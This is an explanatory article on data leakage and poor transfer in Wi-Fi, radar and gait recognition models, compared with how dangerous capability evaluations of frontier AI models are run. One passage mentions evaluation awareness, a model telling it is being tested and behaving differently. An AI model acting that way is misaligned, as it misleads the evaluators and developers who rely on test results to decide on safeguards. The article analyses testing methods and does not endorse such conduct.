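# Why laboratory accuracy overstates what sensing models do in use, and whether dangerous capability evaluations share the error

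## What sensing models and dangerous capability evaluations measure

Sensing models are machine-learning systems that use Wi-Fi signals, radar echoes or video of someone's walk to infer who is in a place or what people there are doing. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a pathogen. Although the two fields have few methods in common, researchers in both run tests under controlled conditions, and people then rely on the results elsewhere. A result's external validity is the degree to which it holds outside the conditions of the test.

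Sensing researchers have measured how poorly test results can carry over to new settings. *CSI-Bench* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which used Wi-Fi signals recorded in ordinary homes, reports that a model told five activities apart with 88% accuracy in familiar conditions but only 55% in a home absent from its training data. The main text attributes both figures to one model, though the appendix leaves some doubt. The question is whether dangerous capability evaluations of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, also overstate what the models can do in use. If they do, alarming results exaggerate the danger, and developers are guarding against abilities that fade outside the test. If the evaluations instead understate those abilities, developers are releasing models with abilities that the tests missed.

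### Wi-Fi, radar and silhouettes

A Wi-Fi transmitter spreads its signal over many narrow frequencies, or subcarriers, and opens every packet with a pattern that the Wi-Fi standard fixes in advance. The receiver compares the pattern that arrived with the pattern that left. For each subcarrier,

y = H × x

where x is the signal sent, y the signal received and H the effect of everything in between. The receiver's estimate of H is the channel state information, or CSI. It is a complex number for each subcarrier: the size records how much that frequency weakened on its way through the room, and the angle records its delay. Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025), in *BFId*, compare the effect to a prism, which treats each wavelength of light a little differently. Wi-Fi devices compute CSI to correct transmission errors, and sensing is a by-product. The detail available has grown a great deal. Older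 equipment usually gives 30 values per measurement, while Cominelli, Gringoli and Restuccia (2023), in *Exposing the CSI*, collected up to 8,192 with Wi-Fi 6 routers.

The signal travels by many paths at once: straight across, off the walls, off the wardrobe, off a human body. If path p has strength aₚ and delay τₚ, then at frequency f

H(f) = Σ aₚ · exp(−j2πfτₚ)

Waving an arm changes a few terms of that sum, and the rest come from the room. So a model trained on raw CSI learns from the person and the furniture together, and nothing in the measurement distinguishes the two.

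Beamforming feedback information (BFI) is a compressed form of CSI. Modern access points use it to steer their signal towards each device. The device measures CSI, reduces it to a set of angles and sends these back unencrypted. *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security* (2026) notes that nearly all modern Wi-Fi devices support BFI. Reading CSI requires modified firmware on particular hardware, whereas ordinary equipment within range can record BFI from every device on the network. However, BFI is less detailed than CSI. In *MultiGait*, Todt, Dissert and colleagues (2026) recorded 199 people with eight kinds of sensor, and their equipment captured roughly 285 packets of CSI a second against 10 of BFI.

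A radar sensor sends out its own signal and times the echoes, so it needs no second device. The millimetre-wave radar in *MultiGait*, a type common in cars, returns a sparse cloud of about 250 points a second, each marking a spot that reflected the signal.

Gait recognition, the identification of people by their walk, usually starts from video. Software cuts the walker out of each frame to make a silhouette, a white figure on a black background, often only 64 pixels square. A silhouette holds little information. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DPAGait* that most small patches of one are entirely white or entirely black. A neural network turns the sequence of silhouettes into a list of numbers, and training makes lists for the same person more alike and lists for different people less alike.

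To identify someone, the system takes a new recording, the probe, and measures its distance from every recording in a labelled gallery. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the closest match in the gallery is the right person. *Exploring Generalized Gait Recognition* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for CASIA-B, an indoor dataset of 124 people filmed from 11 angles. Researchers train on 74 people and test on the other 50. For each test subject, four ordinary walks go into the gallery, and the probes are two more ordinary walks, two with a bag and two in a coat.

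### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

Researchers building a sensing model divide their recordings into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they hold back to measure its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues use 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for the test. Which recordings go into each set matters much more than the percentages.

In an in-distribution test, the test recordings come from the same people, places, devices and sessions as the training recordings. In a transfer test, at least one of these is absent from the training recordings, and the researcher measures accuracy without retraining the model. *A Survey on Wi-Fi Sensing Generalizability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of accuracy to differences between devices, bodies and surroundings. It helps to report which of these changed, because a model may stay accurate with a new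 body but not with a new router.

Suppose a volunteer sits in one chair for three minutes while a receiver logs CSI. The researcher cuts the log into five-second pieces and assigns them at random to training and test sets. Both sets then share the same chair, shirt and door positions, and the model can score well by matching any of these. This is data leakage, where training and test data share information that will be missing in use, which inflates the score. The corresponding fault in language models is contamination, where the training data includes test questions or close copies of them. Todt and colleagues argue in *MultiGait* that researchers should split gait data by session, since clothing and lighting change between sessions. Only three of the earlier gait datasets they list recorded people in more than one session.

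Overlap between training and test data is not always leakage. If a family trains a fall detector in its own living room and uses it there, the in-distribution score is the relevant one, at least until someone moves the furniture. The same score is misleading when a manufacturer uses it to advertise the detector to other households.

Gait benchmarks don't quite fit the definitions. In the standard CASIA-B test, the people are new but the cameras, walking path and set of coats are the same as in training. Zhou and colleagues count this as testing within a domain, and use "cross-domain" only for tests on a different dataset.

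### A transfer test is not a harder benchmark

Published results from transfer tests and harder benchmarks look alike. In a transfer test, a researcher trains a model on dataset A and tests it on dataset B. With a harder benchmark, the researcher trains and tests the model on B, which happens to be difficult. Only the transfer test measures how much performance the model loses when it is used on a different dataset.

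*Gait Recognition in the Wild* (2022) reports that a method named GaitSet reaches 84% rank-1 accuracy on CASIA-B, 87% on the large indoor dataset OU-MVLP and 46% on GREW, an outdoor dataset of 26,345 people filmed by 882 cameras. Researchers train GaitSet afresh for each dataset, and the 46% comes from a version trained on GREW's own training recordings. The gap of about 40 points therefore reflects a harder task, though readers could easily mistake it for one trained model's loss of accuracy outdoors. Better methods have since narrowed the gap, and by 2025, according to Zhou and colleagues, the state of the art on GREW had reached 80%. This is progress, but it doesn't show how well a network trained on GREW would work in a different setting, such as a supermarket.

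Lin and colleagues write that GaitSet and similar methods "suffer significant performance degradation when deployed on outdoor datasets". "Deployed" suggests that a model trained in the laboratory was then used outdoors, but the published outdoor scores for these methods usually come from models newly trained on the outdoor datasets.

Models can also do well on real transfer tests. In *Two-Stage Multi-View Gait Recognition with a Re-Embedding Network* (2026), a network trained on OU-MVLP and tested on CASIA-B without retraining reached 100% rank-1 accuracy when it combined three camera angles, and between 85% and 100% from a single angle. Both are clean indoor datasets, which probably explains much of this accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy across datasets rises with the similarity between them. A high transfer score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the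 test data differ from the training data.

### Retained accuracy above chance

Raw drops in accuracy are hard to compare, because different tasks have different floors. A model that picks at random among five equally common activities is right 20% of the time, and this is its chance level. Between two options the chance level is 50%. A fairer measure of what survives is

retained accuracy above chance = (accuracy in new conditions − chance) ÷ (in-distribution accuracy − chance)

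A hypothetical detector tells five activities apart with 90% accuracy in the flat where its makers trained it and 55% in the flat next door. Chance accuracy is 20%, so the detector retains (55 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20), or 50%, of its accuracy above chance. If it had the same two scores when telling only falls from everything else, chance accuracy would be 50%. Its accuracy would still drop by 35 points, but it would retain only (55 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50), or 12.5%, of its accuracy above chance and be close to useless next door.

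The formula assumes that all answers are equally common. If nine recordings in ten show no fall, a detector that never reports one scores 90%, so a useful detector must score above that. With a gallery of a thousand people, chance is about 0.1%, and the formula is nearly the same as the ratio of the two scores. The formula also does not distinguish a model's failure to transfer from harder conditions in the new place. Where researchers have trained a second model in the new place, its score shows how much of the loss comes from difficulty alone.

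### Dangerous capability evaluations

A dangerous capability is harder to define than a correctly recognised walk. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm, so the danger depends on who is using the model. A model that explains a laboratory technique adds nothing for an expert who knows it, and may add little for a novice with no laboratory. It is most useful to someone who has the equipment but lacks the explanation. CSIS therefore wants evaluators to name the harmful outcome, the actor, what the actor already has and which obstacle the model removes.

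Few tests do all of that. The simplest are sets of expert questions. Others give the model a computer and a task, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software. The uplift trial comes closest to the CSIS definition, because it compares how people with and without an AI model perform on the same task. The main areas tested are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, and autonomous work such as long software projects. Autonomous work matters because a model that works alone needs no malicious human to supply the labour.

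Evaluators score a sensing model by counting its correct answers on a set of recordings. A language model's result also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning, attempts and computing budget used to bring out its best performance. Elicitation includes getting past refusals, which can otherwise pass for inability, so some developers supply a version of the model without the training that makes it decline harmful requests. A success shows that the model can do the task under the test's conditions, while a failure shows only that this evaluator, with these tools and this much time, did not get it to do so. Language model tests also face a problem that Wi-Fi sensing tests do not, called evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested and so perhaps to behave differently.

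AI developers run most of these tests on their own models. Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation run others, and independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research run the rest. According to a Royal Australian Air Force briefing, the US center will test major firms' models for cybersecurity and national security risks before public release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that many outside evaluators can only send prompts and read outputs, and cannot see the model's internal workings. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

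Developers use the results of dangerous capability evaluations to make decisions under frontier safety policies, which commit them to keeping the risks of their models at an acceptable level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. Typically, the developer sets a capability level that would call for stronger protection, then tests for it during training, before release and after release. If a model reaches that level, or the developer can't rule out that it has, the developer adds safeguards such as filters on dangerous requests, restricts who may use the model, or holds it back. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), guidance from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, also covers early-warning indicators and controlled early deployments.

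So an error in the test becomes an error in the decision. Charnock and colleagues use the standard terms "false positive" for overestimating a dangerous capability and "false negative" for missing one that exists. False positives cost money, cause delays and somewhat damage credibility. False negatives may harm people who never used the model.

### The positions in dispute

Researchers agree that sensing models often lose accuracy in new conditions, but they disagree about whether this can be fixed. Some consider the loss fundamental, because the room is part of the signal and a model can never fully separate the two. Cominelli and colleagues leaned this way in 2023, when they judged the path to truly environment-independent sensing "still uncertain". Others think the loss can be repaired. Wang and colleagues review over 200 papers, many of which offer repairs: antennas placed around the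 subject, measurements of motion that stationary furniture barely affects, training methods that favour features common to many rooms, and brief retraining in the new setting. Much depends on what the repair requires. A method that needs fresh labelled recordings from every new home is useful, but it has not passed a transfer test, because the recordings make the home familiar to the model.

The three positions on dangerous capability evaluations differ over what the tests leave out. Some people think evaluations overstate the danger, because after a model writes out a laboratory procedure, somebody still has to obtain the materials and make the procedure work. Others think evaluations understate the danger, because a determined user may have better tools, more attempts and many more weeks than the evaluator had. A third group thinks that whether evaluations overstate or understate the danger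 depends on the area. An attack on a computer network takes place entirely on computers, so a test can closely resemble a real attack, but most of the work of making a pathogen happens at a laboratory bench, which no question set includes.

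## The case that laboratory accuracy overstates Wi-Fi activity recognition

There are physical reasons to expect a Wi-Fi model trained in one room to do badly in another, and transfer tests show that it does. But part of the published gap between laboratory accuracy and accuracy in new rooms arose because the way researchers split their recordings into training and test sets inflated the laboratory scores. The distinction matters because a better model might work in new rooms but would not correct the inflated scores.

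### How the room gets into the signal

The paths that make up H fall into two groups. Static paths run straight from transmitter to receiver or bounce off walls and furniture, and their sum, Hs, stays constant as long as nobody moves anything. Moving paths bounce off the body, and their sum, Hd, changes as the body moves. So

H = Hs + Hd

Most activity recognition methods use only the amplitude of CSI, |H|, as *XAI2CSI* (2026) notes. Phase is less reliable, because the clocks of the transmitter and receiver never quite agree. Squaring the amplitude gives the power:

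|H|² = |Hs|² + |Hd|² + 2|Hs||Hd| cos φ

where φ is the angle between Hs and Hd. The term |Hs|² comes from the room and |Hd|² from the body. The last term, called the cross term, multiplies the two together. According to *Rethinking RSSI for WiFi Sensing* (2026), it is often stronger than |Hd|². Suppose the static paths have a combined strength of 1 and the moving paths 0.1. Then |Hd|² is only 0.01, while the cross term can swing between −0.2 and +0.2. Nearly everything that a model can learn about the body from the power comes through a term that also contains the room.

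With a single moving path, the angle is

φ = θ + 2πd/λ

where d is the length of the path from transmitter to body to receiver, λ is the wavelength and θ depends mainly on the static paths. At 5.18 GHz, a common Wi-Fi frequency, the wavelength is about 5.8 cm. Each time d grows by that much, the cosine completes a full cycle. A hand that moves 3 cm can be enough, because the movement lengthens the path on both sides of the hand.

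The same small gesture can lower the power in one room and raise it in another. Suppose the gesture lengthens d by a quarter of a wavelength in both rooms. In the first, φ starts at 0°, so the cosine drops from 1 to 0 and the power falls from 1.21 to 1.01. In the second, φ starts at 180°, so the cosine rises from −1 to 0 and the power rises from 0.81 to 1.01. Moving a sofa within one room could also reverse the direction of the change, if the sofa reflects enough of the signal to change θ.

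The starting angle also affects how much signal there is. A breath that lengthens the path by a twentieth of a wavelength, about 3 mm, changes the cosine by 0.05 if φ starts at 0° and by 0.31 if it starts at 90°, so the same breath can produce a signal about six times as large.

Subtracting the average power over time removes only part of the room's effect. It eliminates |Hs|², but the cross term still contains both |Hs| and θ. The preprocessing in CSI-Bench removes even less. Zhu and colleagues subtract a single mean, taken over the whole five-second sample, which removes the overall signal level. But the static paths also strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, and this pattern stays in the data, where the model can learn it.

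Position matters even if the room stays the same. The path length changes at the rate

v · (u₁ + u₂)

where v is the velocity of the hand, and u₁ and u₂ are arrows of length one that point to the hand from the transmitter and the receiver. All the points with the same d lie on an ellipse with the two devices at its foci (in three dimensions, an egg-shaped surface). A hand that moves along the ellipse barely changes φ, while a hand that cuts across it changes φ quickly. Someone who turns by 90° and repeats a gesture can therefore turn a strong signal into a faint one. *MotionQ* (2026) describes this as a Wi-Fi link observing a projection of the motion, which depends on where the devices and the person are. *Beyond Physical Labels* (2026) draws the awkward conclusion that one gesture can yield different CSI and different gestures can yield similar CSI. Even the distance between a device and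 the nearest wall affects sensing, according to *Wall-Proximity Matters* (2024).

A new chipset can also change what the model's inputs represent. Among the devices that Zhu and colleagues used, an NXP chip reports 58 subcarriers on a 40 MHz channel and a Broadcom chip reports 28, because Broadcom groups them differently. To make the inputs equal in size, the researchers cut off the surplus or fill the gap with zeros. The twentieth number in the input then stands for different frequencies on different chips. Some cheap devices also work only at 2.4 GHz, where the wavelength is about 12.5 cm, so the same arm movement takes the cosine through fewer than half as many cycles.

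*A Tutorial-cum-Survey on Self-Supervised Learning for Wi-Fi Sensing* (2025) reports that models trained on one hardware setup often fail on other chipsets, antennas or brands. But some of this loss may come from how the input is formatted. In *UniCSI Towards a Universal Wi-Fi CSI Encoder for Ubiquitous Human Sensing* (2026), the accuracy of models with a fixed input grid fell towards chance on difficult transfer tests, while a model built to accept any number of subcarriers transferred successfully.

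### What CSI-Bench measured

CSI-Bench is the broadest test of these predictions so far. Zhu and colleagues at the sensing company Origin Research collected over 461 hours of CSI from 35 people in 26 environments, mostly homes, with 16 types of device. The devices were ordinary smart plugs, speakers and routers, and participants put them wherever they liked.

The transfer tests use a subset of the data, from six people, six homes and 11 devices. The participants walked, ran, jumped, waved, or sat and breathed. They walked at four distances from the device, from 0.5 to 3.5 metres. The researchers held back one person, one home and two devices (an Amazon smart plug and an Echo Spot) for these tests. The table gives the accuracy of their Transformer, a type of neural network.

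| Task | Guessing evenly | Familiar conditions | New device | New home | New person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of five activities | 20% | 88.06% | 61.82% | 54.92% | 54.72% |
| Which of four distances | 25% | 86.41% | 30.68% | 29.67% | 30.26% |
| Which of six people | 16.7% | 99.55% | 59.94% | not tested | not applicable |

In a new home, the activity model retains 51% of its above-chance accuracy, or (54.92 − 20) ÷ (88.06 − 20). It also retains 51% with a new person, and 61% with a new device. The distance model retains only 8% in a new home, or (29.67 − 25) ÷ (86.41 − 25). A likely reason is that amplitude doesn't directly measure distance, so the model has to learn the amplitude pattern that somebody 1.5 metres away produces in a particular room with a particular device.

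The choice of network makes little difference. Zhu and colleagues tried seven, from a very simple one to several built on the Transformer, and all scored between 52% and 59% on activities in the new home.

Later work has improved results more for new people than for new homes. *FSTC-Encoder* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports weighted F1 scores on CSI-Bench activities of 52.6% in a new home and 59.9% with a new person. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and the weighting gives common activities more influence. The best of the seven networks from 2025 had scored about 52% on both tests, so the gain is less than one point for new homes and roughly eight for new people. Results can be worse still on new devices. In *CSI-Agent* (2026), the CORAL method scored 0.98 on familiar CSI-Bench data and 0.27 on new devices, using a version of F1 that counts every class equally.

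The loss of accuracy is smaller on some datasets. FSTC-Encoder averaged 92% accuracy on Widar3.0, a dataset of hand gestures, in tests that changed several conditions at once. However, Widar3.0 covers only three environments and one type of receiver.

### How far to trust the figure of one half

The 0.51 for activities is uncertain because it assumes that the five activities are equally common, and they probably are not. The distance task seems to consist of the walking samples, and it has 20,300 samples compared with 41,500 in the activity task. If so, a model that always answers "walking" is right about 49% of the time. With 49% as the floor, retained accuracy in a new home drops from 0.51 to about 0.15.

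The Transformer did more than always answer "walking". Its weighted F1 in the new home was 47%, whereas always answering "walking" would score about 32% under the same assumption. Still, its 55% accuracy is much less impressive compared with the 49% that constant answer would get than with a baseline of 20%.

Another uncertainty is that the drop in accuracy may be smaller than it appears. Zhu and colleagues trained one Transformer on all three tasks together and others on single tasks. The joint model scored the 88%, while a Transformer trained only on activities scored 75% in familiar conditions. The appendix lists the transfer results among the models trained on single tasks. If that placement is right, the correct starting point is 75%, and retained accuracy is 0.63 with the 20% floor.

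The study also covered only six people and six homes, and its transfer tests rest on one held-out person and one held-out home. The published margins of about one percentage point show only how much the result varied when the researchers retrained the model, not how much it would vary from home to home, which is what a buyer would want to know. The tests may not separate the effect of a new person from that of a new home. If each participant made recordings mainly in their own home, then the "new person" test also changed the home, and the "new home" test also changed the person. The two scores differ by only 0.2 points, which is consistent with this overlap but doesn't prove it. The overlap would also help explain how the model identified six people with 99.55% accuracy, since it could have done so by recognising their homes.

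The familiar-conditions score may itself be too high. Each participant performed an activity for three to six minutes, and the researchers cut the recording into non-overlapping five-second windows. They put 70% of the windows in the training set, preserving the balance of activities and environments, but do not mention keeping windows from the same recording together. If they shuffled the windows, around 91% of those in the test set would have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set (1 − 0.3², since each of the two neighbours has a 30% chance of falling outside it). Consecutive windows of an activity such as walking look much alike, so the model would be tested on data very similar to its training data.

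Such leakage would raise the 88% but not the 55%. Part of the drop would then reflect a real failure to transfer, and part would reflect an inflated score that the model could not have matched even in the same home a week later. Testing the same people in the same homes on a later day would separate the two, but CSI-Bench doesn't define such a test.

CSI-Bench also has a fall detection task, in which the Transformer scored 97% on samples rated easy and 65% on those rated hard, where guessing would score about 50%. The hard samples include poor-quality CSI from cheap ESP32 chips. The researchers did not exclude the hard conditions from training, so the result measures performance on harder samples, not transfer to new conditions. Still, it suggests that a model that averages 94% can come close to failing on the kind of hardware found in a cheap smart plug.

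### What random splits do to the score

*Too Good To Be True* (Tello, Degeler and Lazovik, 2024) examined random splitting across activity recognition, mainly with wearable and motion sensors. Overlapping windows leak information because they share measurements. Tello and colleagues argue that neighbouring windows leak information even without overlap when an activity goes on for a while.

Their most useful experiment used data from a single home with motion and door sensors. With a random split, a standard model averaged 93.5% accuracy across the activities. When the researchers kept all the windows from each day together, so that the model was tested on days absent from its training data, the average fell to 55.6%. Accuracy for taking morning or evening medicine fell from at least 88% to below 10%. The home and its sensors had not changed, so new rooms or hardware can't explain the fall.

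The single-home experiment was an extreme case, though, because each window of 30 sensor events began one event after the previous window, so neighbours shared 29 events. In a test with body-worn sensors, separating people between the training and test data reduced accuracy much less, from 89.4% to 81.6%. The paper prints the same separated scores for another dataset, which looks like a copying error, so that result is best left aside. The windows in CSI-Bench do not overlap, so any leakage there is probably milder than in the single-home experiment.

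Tello and colleagues list 18 studies from 2017 to 2023 that cut data into windows and split the windows at random. They chose the studies as examples, so the list is weak evidence of how common the practice is, and few of the 18 concern radio signals.

The clearest demonstration for Wi-Fi is *Mitigating Data Leakage in a WiFi CSI Benchmark for Human Action Recognition* (2024), by Domonkos Varga of Nokia Bell Labs. Varga re-examined a public dataset of 420 samples, in which three volunteers each performed seven actions 20 times. The researchers who collected it had put a random 75% of the samples in the training set, so all three volunteers could appear in both the training and test sets. Varga rebuilt their four neural networks and trained each one twice, once with a random split and once on two volunteers, with the third held out for testing.

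| Network | Published accuracy | Retrained, random split | Retrained, third person held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D convolutional | 95.5% | 92.2% | 66.4% |
| 1D convolutional | 87.4% | 86.9% | 55.0% |
| LSTM | 89.2% | 89.3% | 61.8% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 94.7% | 93.6% | 62.2% |

The audit is convincing because Varga nearly reproduced the published results with a random split (the middle column), which makes it hard to blame the later drop on faulty copies of the networks. With the third person held out, accuracy falls to between 63% and 70% of the published figures. Varga gives the range as 63% to 72%, but the 72% comes from comparing the 2D network with its retrained score instead of its published one. Chance accuracy is one in seven. Measured against the retrained scores, the networks keep between 56% and 67% of their accuracy above chance.

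However, the test set contained only one person. The third volunteer supplied 140 samples, so sampling error alone gives a margin of about eight points either way, and that margin covers only other samples from the same volunteer. The networks might have scored 80% or 40% on someone with a more typical way of sitting down, and the data can't rule out either. The networks also had less training data, with 280 samples from two people instead of the 315 from three in the random split. If the volunteers made their recordings at different times, holding out a person also held out a recording session. On the other hand, the room and equipment stayed the same, so the test was easier than one in a new home would be.

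*Why Partitioning Matters* (2025), by Varga and a co-author, audited another method on the same recordings. This method turns CSI into pictures and picks out the edges before a neural network classifies them. Accuracy again came close to the published scores when the same people appeared in the training and test data, but it fell to 60.7% when the people were kept separate. Falling was among the actions that suffered most, although in the 2024 audit it had remained easy to recognise in the new person. With only 20 test samples per action, neither result is strong evidence about whether Wi-Fi can detect a stranger's fall.

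The 2025 audit also shows that a bad split between training and test data can mislead engineers, who often store a network's numbers less precisely to fit it on a small device. When the same people appeared in both sets, accuracy was still about 93% with five bits per number, which would reassure anyone designing a product. When the sets contained different people, accuracy started at 60.7%, declined more steadily as precision fell, and reached 52.9% at three bits.

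Datasets with more people give results at least as bad. In *Critical Analysis of Data Leakage in WiFi CSI-Based Human Action Recognition* (2024), Varga rebuilt ImgFi, a method with a published precision (the share of a model's answers of a given type that are correct) of 99.9%. When no one appeared in both the training and test data, precision was 23.4% on WiAR, a dataset of ten people, and 47.4% on Widar3.0. This reconstruction was less exact, since it scored slightly below the published figure even when the same people appeared in both. An unreported step in the original training may explain that gap, but it could hardly explain a fall of more than 50 points.

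Varga and a co-author believe that the vast majority of Wi-Fi activity studies use data from the same people for training and testing. They describe this as an impression and say that a proper count would require rebuilding a great many studies.

### One person in two rooms

*Validation of Practicality for CSI Sensing Utilizing Machine Learning* (Tanaka, Funakoshi and colleagues, 2024) tested, on a small scale, how accurate posture-recognition models are when the room changes but the person stays the same. A participant stood, sat and lay down between a router and a set of antennas in a room of 5 by 3 metres. The researchers trained five models on 5,400 samples, and the best two identified the posture with 85% and 86% accuracy. They then collected 300 new samples from the same participant in a room of 6.6 by 4.7 metres, with the router and antennas at the same height and the same distance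 apart. All five models scored between 28% and 34% in the second room, about the same as the 33% expected from guessing among three postures.

In the new room, one of the two best models labelled almost every sample "sitting", so it correctly identified 93% of the sitting samples, 4% of the standing ones and none of the lying ones.

The study has obvious weaknesses. It describes a single participant, yet also mentions taking account of differences in age and build. The researchers drew the first room's test samples at random from the same collection as the training samples, so leakage may have raised the 85% accuracy there. But leakage can't explain the chance-level score in the second room.

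Posture is also unusually hard to recognize. Apart from breathing, someone sitting still doesn't move, so their body is a static reflector like the walls and furniture, and the model can't use movement to tell the person from the room. Walking or waving makes part of the signal fluctuate, which may be why the activity models in CSI-Bench kept some of their accuracy in a new home while the posture models kept none.

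The same reasoning helps explain why Wi-Fi sensing already sells. *Scaling WiFi Sensing to Millions of Commodity Devices for Ubiquitous Home Monitoring* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a home monitoring system from the company behind CSI-Bench that runs on more than 10 million routers and 100 million smart bulbs. These figures don't measure accuracy, but a product that failed in every new home would probably not have spread so far. Software can detect movement from fluctuations in power, because a moving body makes the cross term fluctuate in almost any room. To tell waving from jumping, it has to interpret the shape of the fluctuation, which depends on the furniture.

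## Identifying people by gait and radio signals: from one session to the next

Published scores for recognising who is walking are often higher than those for recognising that someone is walking, even though the task sounds harder. Scores like CSI-Bench's 99.55% for telling six people apart deserve suspicion. Volunteers usually visit a laboratory only once, so data leakage can let a model recognise the visit instead of the person. Researchers can check which it has learned by inviting people back. A group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) published near-perfect results from single visits in 2025, and later published results from people who returned.

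### One visit each

For BFId, Todt and colleagues had 197 people walk back and forth through a room in which Wi-Fi devices were exchanging data, while another device recorded the BFI. Each visit lasted up to an hour and included about 40 ordinary walks, plus walks in a hurry, with a backpack, with a crate of bottles and through a turnstile. Technical faults spoiled some recordings, so the main result covers 161 people.

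An average walk produced about 40 BFI reports, each containing 740 numbers. A neural network processed the reports in order and assigned a probability to each of the 161 people. After training on 80% of the ordinary walks, it identified the right person in 99.5% of the rest, compared with 0.6% for guessing. The same design reached 82.4% with CSI from 170 people. The researchers had expected CSI to do better because it is more detailed, and they suggest that the compression behind BFI removes noise.

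Because the split was random, walks from the same visit ended up in both the training and the test data. Todt and colleagues checked whether the network was recognising the visit instead of the person. They had recorded the empty room for 45 seconds before each volunteer came in. A network that had learned the state of the room at that hour should have matched the empty-room recording to the volunteer who came just before or just after. Its top two guesses were right only 2.3% of the time, about the rate expected from two random guesses if either volunteer counted as correct.

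The check is sensible, but it can only detect cues that are present in an empty room. Shoes, trousers and pocket contents also affect radio waves, and they usually stay the same for a whole visit. Even the room can affect the signal in ways that appear only when somebody walks through it, because the cross term disappears when nothing moves.

Two other results suggest that the network may have relied on build or clothing more than on movement. The researchers trained it on ordinary walks and tested it on the other kinds. With BFI, it still identified people reliably when they hurried or went through the turnstile, although both change how the legs move. With CSI, accuracy on those two fell to around 10%. Deleting BFI reports from each walk also reduced accuracy only slightly. People take roughly two steps a second and BFI arrives about ten times a second, so a thinned recording soon has too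 few reports to trace a stride. Todt and colleagues say they don't know exactly how gait influences the reports.

The researchers recorded from four device positions, and BFI worked well from each as long as the training and test walks came from the same one. When they trained on one position and tested on the other three, accuracy was below 5%. The best result between two positions was a little over 25%, and those two differed only in antenna height.

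KIT's press release, *The Spy Who Came in from the WiFi* (2025), is less guarded than the paper. It describes almost 100% accuracy in a study with 197 participants, "independently of the perspective or their gait", but accuracy is independent of perspective only if the attacker trains a separate network for each position. The release also warns that people who regularly pass a café with Wi-Fi could be identified there and recognised later by public authorities or companies. This surveillance threat depends on recognising people on a later day, which the experiment didn't test. The paper lists long-term robustness as an open question.

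### The same people months later

MultiGait answers that question for current methods. Todt and colleagues recorded 199 people in November 2024 and invited all of them back in February and March 2025. Of these, 64 returned, 36 for one more session and 28 for two. The November recordings probably overlap with those for BFId, since both were made in the same month at the same institute, with the same router, network cards and five kinds of walk.

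Eight sensors recorded each walk at once, from four viewpoints. Besides radar, CSI and BFI, the sensors were ordinary video, depth, near-infrared and thermal cameras, and lidar, which measures distances with a laser. Most of the recognition systems for the camera and lidar data work from silhouettes or similar images of the walker.

In the single-session experiment, the researchers picked one session per person and held back 20% of the walks for testing. The best system for each sensor scored above 99%, except radar's, which scored 83%. In the multi-session experiment, they held out the whole second session and trained on the others, so no test walk came from a visit used in training. The table compares the two experiments for a viewpoint at hip height, directly across from the walking path. The last column uses one in 199 as chance accuracy.

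| Sensor | Recognition system | Same session | Different session | Retained above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | GaitBase | 100.0% | 76.7% | 77% |
| Lidar | LidarGait | 100.0% | 74.5% | 74% |
| Thermal camera | GaitBase | 100.0% | 71.7% | 72% |
| Video | GaitBase | 100.0% | 58.6% | 58% |
| Near-infrared camera | GaitBase | 100.0% | 50.7% | 50% |
| CSI | BFId | 83.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
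| Radar | SRPNet | 83.4% | 1.4% | 1% |
| BFI | BFId | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0% |

With BFI, the accuracy of the method behind the press release fell from near-perfect to roughly the level of guessing. CSI did no better, as none of the four CSI systems exceeded 2.1% from any viewpoint. At most 64 people appear in the test, so a network that gave the same name every time could score about 1.6% if that person was among them. One of the CSI systems, LW-WiID, had scored 99.6% within a session, but its multi-session row is identical to another system's, which may be a copying error.

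Radar did better across sessions than the table suggests. Todt and colleagues write that radar and Wi-Fi systems do not significantly exceed chance, but SRPNet identified 9.1% of walks across sessions from the left-hand viewpoint, well above any plausible guessing rate. Within a single session, it had scored only 18.9% from that viewpoint. The researchers had tuned each system's settings on single-session data from the hip-height viewpoint, which gave SRPNet its best score within a session (83.4%) and its worst across sessions (1.4%).

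Single-session scores also did not show which camera method would work best in a different session. On video from the hip-height viewpoint, GaitBase, GaitPart and GEINet all scored between 99.6% and 100% within a session. In a different session, they scored 58.6%, 46.0% and 35.6% respectively.

The exact percentages are uncertain. As in CSI-Bench, the published margins cover only the variation from retraining the network, not from using different volunteers. If a network tends to recognise either all of a person's walks or none of them, a sample of 64 people gives a margin of about 12 points either way for video. That makes the ranking of the cameras somewhat uncertain, but it is too small to explain BFI's poor result.

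The test was also easier than identifying people on a street would be. The sensors were in the same laboratory, one person walked at a time, and the researchers had asked volunteers to avoid loose clothing and heels. But the training data contained only one or two sessions per person, which gives a network little chance to learn what stays the same between visits.

Todt and colleagues suspect that the cameras kept much more of their accuracy than the radios because of the type of network. Most of the radio systems learn to assign recordings to a fixed list of names, while most of the camera systems learn to judge how alike two recordings are. They didn't test this explanation, and one system is partial evidence against it. GEINet also trains on a fixed list of names, yet it kept 36% accuracy on video and 53% with lidar.

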